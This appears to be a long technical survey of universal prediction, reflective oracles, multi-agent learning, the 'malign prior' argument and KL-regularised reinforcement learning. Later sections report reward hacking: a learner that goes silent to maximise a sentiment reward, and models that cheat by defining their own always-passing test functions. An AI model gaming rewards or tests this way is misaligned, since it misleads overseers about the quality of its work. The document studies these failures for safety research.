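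The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, T would never output 1, so the answer would be false. If it always answered no, T would always output 1, so that answer would also be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the rules then permit a random answer. A predictor that uses the oracle still guesses T's output wrongly half the time, but it assigns the correct probability.

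Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class that contains its own Bayesian agents. The construction has three parts.

- Some machines may run forever without producing an output. The oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1, so every machine has a complete set of probabilities.
- The Bayesian mixture of all these machines is itself the output of a machine with access to the oracle.
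- To choose between two actions, an agent sets up a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the actions, and queries whether this exceeds ½. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is equally good.

The class therefore contains every computable policy as well as the best replies to beliefs about the class. A program can also approximate one of these oracles. It searches through tables of answers, where the kth table covers the first k queries to a precision of 2^(−k), and it backtracks whenever a table has no consistent extension. The answers eventually settle, which makes the oracle *limit-computable*, but nobody can tell when they have settled. An agent that stops the search after a fixed amount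 of computation is an ordinary program, so a defiant program can again defeat its predictions.

### What the players learn

Leike and colleagues claimed that, with such a class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players in any known repeated game. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier work neither proved this nor constructed the class of policies it needs, and they supply both the proof and the construction. They also correct the claim that each player must know the others are Bayesian.

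One example is *matching pennies*, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random with equal probability. If the players care little about later rounds, their play comes close to this. The result is surprising because a Bayesian always has a best reply that involves no randomness. The oracle supplies the randomness when the two sides of the coin have exactly equal value.

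Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if the payoffs change by small random amounts, such exact ties have probability zero and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle can make the values tie exactly through the probabilities it assigns to machines that never produce an output. Their reply answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the players' randomness depend on an arbitrary feature of the oracle.

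If the players don't know the game, having a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies whose dogmatic priors make each expect a bad outcome if it departs from its fixed policy. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always shows heads and wins one third. Both learn to predict their own rewards correctly, but either could win every round by changing policy while the other's stayed the same.

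*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. It therefore explores by sometimes acting on hypotheses it considers unlikely. Leike and colleagues show that if all players use Thompson sampling in any computable game, the probability that each is within ε of its best reply tends to one, for every ε above zero. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. They may still respond badly in situations that never come up, because they get no data about those situations.

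All these results require every player to use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and each yields a different class of policies. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption for people in general, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### Predicting oneself

AIXI predicts its observations but treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues propose an agent that predicts both. Each of its hypotheses is a *universe*, a program that prints the agent's actions and observations in a single sequence. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes it has taken it and works out what the weighted universes then predict.

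This changes what the agent expects from others like itself. Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent like AIXI that knows the moves are independent assigns the same probability c to the other player cooperating, whichever action it is considering. Its expected payoff is 1 + 4c from defecting and 3c from cooperating, so it defects.

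The self-predicting agent gives weight q to universes in which the other player is a copy and makes the same choice. Suppose that in the remaining universes the other player cooperates half the time, and that every universe gives the agent's own two actions equal probability, so conditioning on either action leaves q unchanged. Cooperating is then worth 3q + 1.5(1 − q), and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q). The agent cooperates if q is above 3/7, or about 43 percent.

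A simplicity prior gives some support to copies, because a universe can store one program and run it twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a Solomonoff-style prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, though this information may be too weak to affect the agent's choice. If the agent's program has 1,000 bits and the instruction to run it again takes 10, the copy is about 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable as any one unrelated program of the same length. But there may be almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such programs, and all unrelated programs together could outweigh the copy by about 1,000 to 1. Ten earlier agreements between the players on yes-or-no choices would cancel this advantage and raise q to about 50 percent. The number of agreements needed depends on the length of the copying instruction, which depends on the universal machine.

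An agent that predicts correctly still needs a decision theory to choose an action. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent evaluates an action only by its effects. Neither player's choice affects the other's, so the agent should defect. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news, which between copies is cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues favour evidential reasoning for agents that are part of the world they predict. A causal theorist can accept their prediction that the copy will make the same choice and still defect.

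The self-predicting agent has a grain of truth only if its prior gives positive weight to the universe that contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with reflective oracles, and with a new kind of oracle that answers queries about the mixture's predictions. The new oracle does not assign outputs to machines that never produce any, but it limits how far ahead the agents can plan and requires them all to share one prior.

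If the agents' priors contain a grain of truth and the agents plan further and further ahead, each agent's policy approaches the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. For example, an agent that always defects never observes whether its copy would cooperate if it did.

### Inclusion and weight

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only some positive weight on the true hypothesis, whether or not the weights favour simplicity. The weights determine how much error the players may make at first and can also determine which equilibrium they reach. In the small prisoner's dilemma example, the players may both cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever, depending on how likely each thought the other was to defect.

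Wyeth and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling stays within the class if the weights add up to one and a program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. The weights 2^(−K) meet neither condition, so the proof does not cover the standard simplicity prior. Thompson sampling seems to need a stronger assumption than positive weights, but they do not prove this. For ordinary Bayesian players, they show how to use weights like 2^(−K) by having the oracle fill in the missing probability.

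Neither speed prior will learn to predict an agent that uses it unless the agent's choices also have a faster explanation. An agent that uses S_Kt is a program, so S_Kt includes it, but its long running time reduces its weight. By the best known method, the agent takes about 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps to predict n symbols, which reduces its weight by about 2ⁿ bits. A program that simply stores the n symbols loses about n bits. After ten symbols, the penalties are roughly 1,024 bits for the agent and 10 bits for the stored copy. An agent that uses S_Fast needs somewhat more than 4ⁿ steps and so loses slightly more than 2n bits. The stored copy also loses about 2n bits under S_Fast, so the agent's program never outweighs it.

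## Hypotheses that contain reasoning agents

The agents in the previous examples live in the world the predictor observes. M also gives weight to programs that simulate other worlds, which may contain reasoning beings too. Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* argues that such beings could control M's predictions when an important decision depends on them. People who accept the argument call M *malign*.

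*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) states the argument more fully, starting from a program that predicts what a person will type next. The program might simulate the person and the room, or the Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It might also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and print their output. M weights these programs only by length, not by running time. The start of the universe may well have a shorter description than the Earth in its present state, and the other universe may have a shorter description than ours.

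The shortest program that produces an output can easily be an indirect one. Xu imagines a version of Python in which every letter of a command must appear ten times in a row. Nearly any program in this language is shortest when written as a single command, "exec", that runs a piece of ordinary Python text. Almost every short program would therefore bypass any safety features of the new language.

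### The argument in six premises

1. Some short programs run whole worlds. The Game of Life has only a few rules, and M does not penalize a program for running them for an enormous time.
2. In some of these worlds, beings evolve that reason and pursue goals, and they gradually gain control of much of their world.
3. They discover their world's laws and realize that a short program could run it. Such a program also needs a rule for taking its output from the world, such as printing the state of one cell at regular intervals. By controlling places that a short rule would read, the beings can affect the weight M gives to a string.
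4. They work out that people in other worlds use M to make important decisions, and what data those people have.
5. They write these data in the readable places, accurately up to the decision, and then add whatever continuation serves their own goals.
6. The program that runs their world and reads those places is shorter than any honest program that fits the same data.

If all six are true, M predicts the continuation that the beings chose. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this would matter. People give a universal predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They want to use the person's answer without waiting. If the beings controlled the prediction, people would get the beings' answer instead.

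Xu argues that a program can be honest until a chosen moment without using extra bits to specify that moment, whereas the patched version of program A needed about 20 to specify the position of its changed symbol. Xu's program contains only the laws of a world and a reading rule, and the beings in that world work out for themselves when to deviate. The only drawback is that not every such world will contain beings who choose to deviate.

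### Counting the bits

A program could predict the images from a camera directly, by simulating our physics and reading off what the camera records. It would have to specify the camera's location in space and time. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁶ cubic centimetres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so picking out one cubic centimetre at one particular second takes about 350 bits. A more efficient description might take fewer. The program also needs a rule for turning the camera's physical state into a string, which could take many more bits.

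The rival program avoids most of this cost because the beings find the camera themselves. They may want to influence many predictions, though, and if they divide their efforts equally among N of them, each gets 1/N of the weight. This costs log₂ N bits, or about 40 bits for a trillion predictions. The rival therefore wins if

(its world) + (its reading rule) + (luck) + log₂ N < (our physics) + (the camera's location and encoding),

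where every term is in bits and "luck" covers the chance that the beings evolve, make the attempt and guess the reading rule correctly.

Xu estimates the first two terms from very short programs that people have written for the Game of Life. The shortest contains about 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life might take 8 bytes, and the reading rule might take 2 bytes. Xu puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Nobody knows whether a pattern that small could produce intelligent life.

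Xu compares this with the data behind an important decision, which may contain a million bytes of information about the world and the decision. Describing a world with reasoners therefore takes up a tiny part of any program that fits such data. The honest program has to fit the same million bytes, however, so the comparison does not show that the rival is favored.

The choice of universal machine may help the beings, because they can concentrate on predictors whose machine gives their own world a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use such a machine, so the beings gain 20 to 30 bits by ignoring the rest. They gain another 10 bits if they also ignore all but the most important thousandth of decisions.

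In an online exchange with Christiano, a critic guessed the penalty for each step. The critic also gave a range for how far they thought each best guess might move with further reflection.

| What the rival program needs | Best guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning beings evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program prints nothing before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how it takes its output | 40 | 18–150 |
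| They choose to imitate data that matter to decisions elsewhere | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later falsify the data | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total | 96 | 47–277 |

The critic compared this total with the length of an honest shortcut, a program that searches simple worlds for data that important decisions depend on and prints them faithfully. The critic guessed that this program would take 30 bits, with a range of 18 to 100. Both programs then need the same extra bits to single out our camera from the other important data, so the camera's location no longer favours the rival. On the best guesses, the honest shortcut is 66 bits shorter and gets almost all the weight.

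Christiano replied that a program could more easily recognize a signal that beings had deliberately made conspicuous than an important decision. Neither of them could measure these quantities, and the ranges overlap, so the sign of the difference is unknown. The exchange does show that comparing the rival only with "our physics plus the camera's location" makes the argument look stronger than it is.

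### Charging for time

Speed priors penalize the long computation that such a world needs, but only by the logarithm of its running time, so a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps gets a penalty of 100 bits. The table compares three programs that have predicted a person equally well so far. Their lengths and running times are invented. The last four columns give minus the base-2 logarithm of each program's weight, with KT used as a weight in the same way as before.

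| Program | Length | Steps | M | S_Kt | S_Fast | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World with reasoners | 200 | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 200 | 700 | 900 | about 2⁵⁰⁰ |
| Our physics and the person's location | 500 | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 500 | 900 | 1,400 | about 2⁴⁰⁰ |
| Stored model of the person | 10⁹ | 2⁴⁰ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ + 40 | 2 × 10⁹ + 40 | about 10¹² |

The log weight of the world with reasoners is 300 bits higher than that of our physics under M and 200 bits higher under S_Kt. The difference grows to 500 bits under S_Fast, which doubles the penalty for length, because the world with reasoners has the shorter program. Its weight would fall below that of our physics only if it took more than 2³⁰⁰ times as long to run as our physics under S_Kt, or more than 2⁶⁰⁰ times as long under S_Fast. The stored model runs fast, but it is a billion bits long, so its weight is far lower under both of these priors.

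KT reverses the order because it adds the number of steps directly. A fixed limit of 2⁶⁰ steps would also leave only the stored model. Both measures get rid of the reasoners' world and our physics, even if that physics is the true account of the person. The predictor then has to learn the person's behaviour as a huge collection of separate facts.

Xu thinks a speed prior might help, since the beings must evolve, learn their physics and simulate other worlds before they can make good predictions. But a world whose inhabitants did all this quickly could still dominate. Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that a fast program may contain slow ones. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for any program that works and run it, because finding one that is also fast would take longer. The program found could waste time on its own goals.

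### Charging for memory

Another option is to penalize the memory a program uses. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses such a prior for an agent modelled on AIXI and designed to have no reason to seek power. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it tries to maximize only the reward it receives before the operator opens the door. It can't affect anything outside the room until the door opens, and by then it has received all its rewards.

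The agent still has to learn that events outside the room don't affect its rewards, because its observations might equally well fit a false model in which they do. The safety proof therefore assumes, roughly, that any sufficiently accurate model with this false feature uses more memory than the true one. Given that assumption and a heavy enough penalty on memory, the agent will probably settle on a model in which influencing the outside world brings no reward. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain that a penalty on time would not be enough, and look for empirical support for the memory assumption.

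A memory penalty could also exclude worlds with reasoners. Suppose each bit of memory halves a program's weight. A world that needs 2¹⁰⁰ bits then has its weight halved 2¹⁰⁰ times, while a running time of 2¹⁰⁰ steps halves it only 100 times under S_Kt. If the beings had to store a full copy of our world inside their own, their program would need more memory than ours, and the honest program would get more weight. But they may need to work out only what one camera records, and their own world may be much smaller than ours. The sealed-room assumption does not rule this out.

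The penalty also applies to the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and they prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whom it consults less and less, but this may take a very long time. If the true program needed 10³⁰ bits of memory, halving its weight for each bit would raise the bound on total prediction error to about 7 × 10²⁹.

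### What the error bound protects against

M's total error on a sequence generated by a program of length k is at most k ln 2. If the beings' program prints a wrong symbol, its weight drops to zero, so the beings can't mislead the predictor forever. Some critics conclude that enough data would solve the problem.

The bound still allows serious harm. With k = 1,000, M gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). Each prediction that gives the truth a probability below one half cuts the sequence's probability by more than half, so there are fewer than 1,000 such predictions. But the beings would choose when these occurred, and they might need only one if it led to a decision that people could not reverse. Collecting more ordinary data does not help, because the odds between the beings' program and the honest one stay the same as long as the beings copy the data accurately.

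Data on questions similar to the important one would help more, because the beings would have to answer them correctly or their hypotheses would lose weight. This would work only if people knew the right answers and the beings could not tell which question mattered. The guarantee has another gap, because its bound applies only to data from a computable source. If people act on M's predictions, later data depend on M and may not come from any program.

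### Whether the beings could find the reader

A program's output has no effect on the world the program runs. The beings therefore can't observe which places the program reads or how it translates them into symbols. For every rule that prints a 1 when a cell is alive, there is an equally short rule that prints a 0 instead. Critics infer that the beings have no idea whether a given action makes a 1 or a 0 more likely.

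The inference leaves out the data that the predictor already has. Suppose the data are 0110, and the beings want M to predict a 1. They write 01101, using live cells for 1. A program with the opposite translation prints 10010, so it is ruled out at the first symbol. Every program that reads this message and still fits the data therefore predicts a 1. The beings need only a better chance of guessing the reading rule than a random short rule has of picking out our camera, and they can write the message in many places at once.

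Xu considers two related objections. First, a simple rule may start reading at the beginning of time, before any beings exist. Programs with this kind of rule fail to match our data, but a rule that starts after a very large number of steps can be almost as short. Second, a simple rule may read a cell at every step, too fast for the beings to control. They could calculate the whole message in advance and broadcast it quickly, or use a slower place if their physics makes that impossible.

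The agents also need a reason to try. Simulating other worlds takes resources that they could use for their own goals, and if our history is sensitive to small details, they would have to simulate it very precisely. Xu answers that one large calculation might give them influence over many worlds. They could also try with a probability of 1 percent, which would reduce their program's weight by less than seven bits.

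As in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the beings' motive depends on their decision theory. Nobody has to run their program for it to count in M, so their actions may have no causal effect on us. They would then have no reason to act under causal decision theory, but they might under evidential decision theory, because their choice of message is evidence about what M predicts. If someone does run a simulation of them, they also have a reason under causal decision theory. The argument needs only some simple world where the beings reason in one of these ways, but the rarer such worlds are, the more bits it takes to specify one.

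### Whether their influence cancels out

Beings in different worlds want different things. Some may push a prediction towards 0 and others towards 1, and if they expect this opposition, they may not try. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple world may dominate. Beings with different goals may also care about different decisions, so those from only a few worlds may compete over each one. A hundred equal competitors could also agree to each act 1 percent of the time.

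If the competing reasoners do act, the honest prediction is not restored even when their influences cancel out. Suppose that the programs containing reasoners together have 1,000 times the weight of the honest programs, and that this weight is split evenly between predicting 0 and predicting 1. M then gives each symbol a probability of about one half, whichever is correct. M matches the honest prediction only if the reasoners don't try to influence it.

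People could give the beings less reason to try to influence predictions made with M. Xu suggests choosing the universal machine based on precise details of history, so that the beings could not target it without simulating those details. This would remove the 20 to 30 bits they gain from knowing the machine, unless simulation takes them few resources or they can cooperate across worlds. The beings may also have nothing to influence if everyone regards M as malign and refuses to use it.

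### Whether the fault lies in M

M is incomputable, and Xu accepts that the argument may therefore have no practical importance. An approximation that runs programs for a short time will never simulate a world long enough for a civilization to appear. But a sufficiently capable predictor could reason about such worlds without running them, as people do when they discuss this argument.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction. A predictor with a different prior might also conclude that its observations probably come from a simulation run by someone with an interest in its answers. If so, changing the measure of simplicity would not be enough to prevent the problem, although the predictor's conclusion would still depend on how much prior weight it gave to simulations.

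Wyeth (2025) argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that M has a more specific fault. A predictor of our universe is presumably part of it, but M does not favour hypotheses in which the predicted world contains the computer making the predictions. A program that runs a foreign world therefore gets the same weight as an equally short program for a world that contains the predictor. Wyeth, who had been sceptical, now gives the argument some credence for this reason but still has many reservations. The debate remains informal. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments* (last edited in February 2026) also lists an essay by Charlie Steiner that accepts that the prior is malign but denies that this is a big deal.

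### When the data are a person's choices

Treating a person's observations as given, as in the umbrella example, may weaken the argument. A program that runs our physics then needs no coordinates for the person, because it can search the simulated world for someone who has had exactly these observations and print what that person does next. It still needs a rule for recognizing observations and actions in a physical world, but the observations supply the roughly 350 bits needed to locate the person. The rival program gains less, because the beings were already doing the searching.

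The danger is greater if someone uses M to find out what people want. Xu discusses a last-resort proposal to have M construct the utility function that will control the entire future. Because so much would depend on that function, beings in simulated worlds would have a very strong motive to influence it. The function might represent their preferences instead of ours, even if M had predicted every human action correctly up to that point.

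## Imitating a person with a universal predictor

An agent can use a universal predictor to choose actions without any account of what a person wants. It observes a trusted person, predicts what that person would do next, and does it. It doesn't matter whether a goal or a habit produces the person's actions, as long as the predictions are right.

Acting on predictions is riskier than making them because actions affect what happens next. An imitator that steers a car into a ditch has reached a situation that the person would have avoided, so it has no record of what the person does there. Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the world restarts, so that a crash has no lasting effect. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop this assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

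### An imitator that asks for help

Their imitator starts with a list of policies the person might be following, each with a prior weight. The list could contain every linear-time program p, weighted by 2^(−|p|). At each step the imitator does the following.

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the person chose.
2. It ranks the policies by weight and forms a *top set*. A policy belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer picks.
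3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the top set contains two policies. One takes an umbrella with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. The imitator takes the umbrella with probability 0.6, leaves it with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

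Let w be the prior weight of the person's true policy, which must be on the list. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy always stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it stays there, the imitator never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the person would. They also show that if θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

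|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Since this sum is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop. Finally, an event that would be extremely unlikely if the person always acted remains unlikely when the imitator takes over, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. This bound is weak because it shrinks only with the logarithm of the event's original probability.

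An experiment tested the imitator on an invented travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant needs a Michelin star, at random, with probabilities that suit the client. There are 3¹², or 531,441, possible sets of probabilities, and a client quits after seeing clear evidence that the choices follow the wrong ones. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator requested help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Requests arrive in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96 percent of them without help.

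The formal bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the policies start with equal weight, so it gives almost no information about the 487. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, whereas the error bound for ordinary Bayesian prediction is only ln(1/w). For a person whose program is 1,000 bits long, the ordinary bound is 693 and this one is above 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible. They name two other weaknesses: a designer has to estimate w to choose α, and no realistic list is likely to contain an exact model of a person.

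### Penalising departures from a model of the person

Many designers want a system that does better than the person it learned from. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to get more reward, but a slightly wrong reward function can lead to very bad behaviour. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the system departs from a *base policy* that people trust. Developers of language models typically do this, using a model trained to predict human text as the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examines what happens when the base policy is a Bayesian model of a trusted person.

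The penalty is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the base policy β to the learner's policy π:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log₂(π(a)/β(a)), summed over all actions a.

The divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that an observer would get from the learner's actions that π rather than β was producing them. If the learner always takes an action that β gives a probability of 1/1,024, the divergence is 10 bits, and if β gives that action a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. Over many steps, the divergence applies to whole sequences of actions, and the paper takes the worst case over what the learner might observe.

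The order of π and β matters because the average is over the actions of whichever policy comes first. With π first, the learner incurs a large penalty for doing what the base policy would almost never do. With β first, a learner could take a fatal action 1 percent of the time, even though the base policy never takes it, and incur a penalty of only 0.0145 bits.

Training a predictor, however, makes the divergence in the other direction, KL(person‖model), small. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the model gives it a probability of 1/1,024. Then KL(person‖model) is about 0.0014 bits, an excellent fit. A learner that copies the model exactly receives no penalty, even though KL(learner‖person) is infinite.

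### Why a simple departure costs few bits

The main theorem concerns ξ, a Bayesian model of the person based on the Solomonoff prior. Let U be the function the learner maximises, x the history so far, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any value v below the best that the learner could achieve according to ξ, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x)) + d bits.

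The constant d covers the code for a search and a few "if" statements. It does not depend on how long the model observed the person or how long the learner will act. The third term is the length of a target that the search uses to identify a good enough policy. The target is v multiplied by ξ(x) because programs can approximate only this product from below, and v can often be adjusted slightly to make the product simple.

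The proof is a variation on patching a program.

1. Take any program s in the mixture. Build a program s′ that behaves like s until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
2. The additional code takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the inequality. So s′ has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
3. Until E happens, s and s′ make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay the same.
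4. After E, the patched programs together hold more than 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them predict π. So ξ gives every sequence of actions more than 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it, and the divergence is less than Δ.

Like the malign hypotheses, the patched programs behave well until a chosen moment, but nobody inside them has to plan anything. Simplicity matters at the second step. A departure that needed a million bits to describe could add a million bits to the program's length, but "find the actions with the highest reward" is a short instruction, however intricate the resulting actions are. ξ also has no penalty for search time, and even the speed prior S_Kt would add a penalty of only 60 bits for a search that made the program 2⁶⁰ times slower.

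Suppose, for illustration, that the patch takes 20 bits, so patched programs hold about a millionth of the weight, and that the remaining programs give each departing action a probability of 1/1,024. The learner's log loss is about 10 bits on the first departing action, 9 on the second and 1 on the third. By then the patched programs hold almost all the weight, because only they predicted these actions well, and the next thousand actions add almost no loss. The total is about 20 bits. A learner with only the unpatched programs would lose 10,000 bits over a thousand such actions.

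Even with a limit below 20 bits, the learner could depart with some probability q and otherwise follow ξ. This uses about 20q bits minus the entropy of the choice, so a limit of 9 bits allows a 50 percent chance of departure. Keeping the chance down to 1 percent would require a limit of about 0.12 bits for the learner's whole lifetime.

More data helps very little, because it can make an unprecedented event familiar but simple new events keep occurring. For example, the process may reach a step whose number has a short description, such as a large power of ten. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A patient learner can copy ξ until such an event, using none of its allowance, and then use all of it.

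The paper also considers limiting the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outcomes. This is worse than limiting the KL divergence, even when the base policy is the person's own. The learner raises the probability only of actions optimal for the flawed reward, including ones the person would never take. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything impossible under the base policy.

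### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and his co-authors ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model close to the state of the art at the time. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the learner's reward. The base policy was Mixtral playing the teacher. The learner had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of an adjustable penalty. The budget was either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits), and the conversation was 256 *tokens* (words or parts of words) long.

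With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. As in the proof, it used much of its budget at the start to establish the pattern of silence, and continuing the pattern used little more. With the smaller budget, it tried the same thing with moderate success. Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the budget left empty replies about as frequent with the smaller budget and made them more frequent with the larger one, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

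When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the teacher with the larger budget in 88.7 percent of cases and to the teacher with the smaller budget in 84.7 percent. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that probably fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations contain such a teacher, so the divergence from real human conversation probably exceeded the 10 nats measured against Mixtral.

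The experiment supports the theory's claim that simple departures incur only a small penalty, although Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture. It does not show that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple, because silence is a simple behaviour whether or not it maximises reward.

Later experiments on other tasks found related problems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models in small grid worlds where the visible reward leaves out a safety goal. Training reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve safety, and sometimes made it worse. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to cheat on programming tasks by defining its own test function that always passes. Without a KL penalty, 49.8 percent of its responses to one type of prompt combined this cheat with a wrong solution. A heavier penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly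 by preventing useful learning, and accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. This fits the theorem's implication that a safe limit must be tight, although cheating may require little KL divergence for reasons other than simplicity.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the learned reward more reliable instead of keeping the learner close to a person. It steers training towards *flat* solutions, where small changes to the network's parameters have little effect, because a learned reward tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in several language-model experiments.

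### A pessimistic base policy

The remedy that Cohen and his co-authors propose is to replace ξ with the imitator that asks for help. Its probability for each action is the minimum over the top set. As long as the person's true policy is in that set, this minimum is never higher than the person's own probability. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person).

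A learner within 10 bits of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 bits of the person, and it can never do anything that the person has zero probability of doing. The paper summarises the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that there may be no policy close to the pessimistic imitator. If two policies in the top set disagree completely, every action has a minimum probability of zero. The learner must then be allowed to decline to act, ideally with a person available to take over. The paper also acknowledges that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people.

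With simplicity weights, the imitator could have to ask for help at almost every step. Suppose the person's program is deterministic and 1,000 bits long, so α must be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the program already holds more than half the weight. At step one trillion, a patched version that does the opposite from that step on might be only 60 bits longer. Its weight is far above α, so it is in the top set and the imitator has to ask. At the next step, the imitator has to ask again because of another patched program. This would continue until the step number took nearly 1,000 bits to describe. The travel agent's imitator avoided the problem because its list contained no policies that change over time.

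A long initial period in which the person makes every choice could help. If the person's program holds half the weight by the end, the designer can set α to 1/200 and still have a 99 percent chance that the program stays in the top set. Patched versions at least eight bits longer then drop out. But the data would have to distinguish one program from all the others that behave almost identically, and the designer would have to know that this had happened. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator or a close approximation, so the paper could not test it. The paper mentions using several trained models as the top set, but expresses reservations about doing so where a catastrophe is possible, because the models may all miss the same possibility.

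### Whether trained networks favour simplicity

These results apply to real systems only if trained networks have something like a simplicity prior. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the prior of a small network directly. The network takes seven bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the network's parameters at random 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated each function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which detects repeated patterns as a file compressor does.

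The probability that the network produced a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's estimated complexity. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the simplicity bias were slightly weaker, with probability falling only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be 65,536 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

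Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that together they had most of the probability. They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

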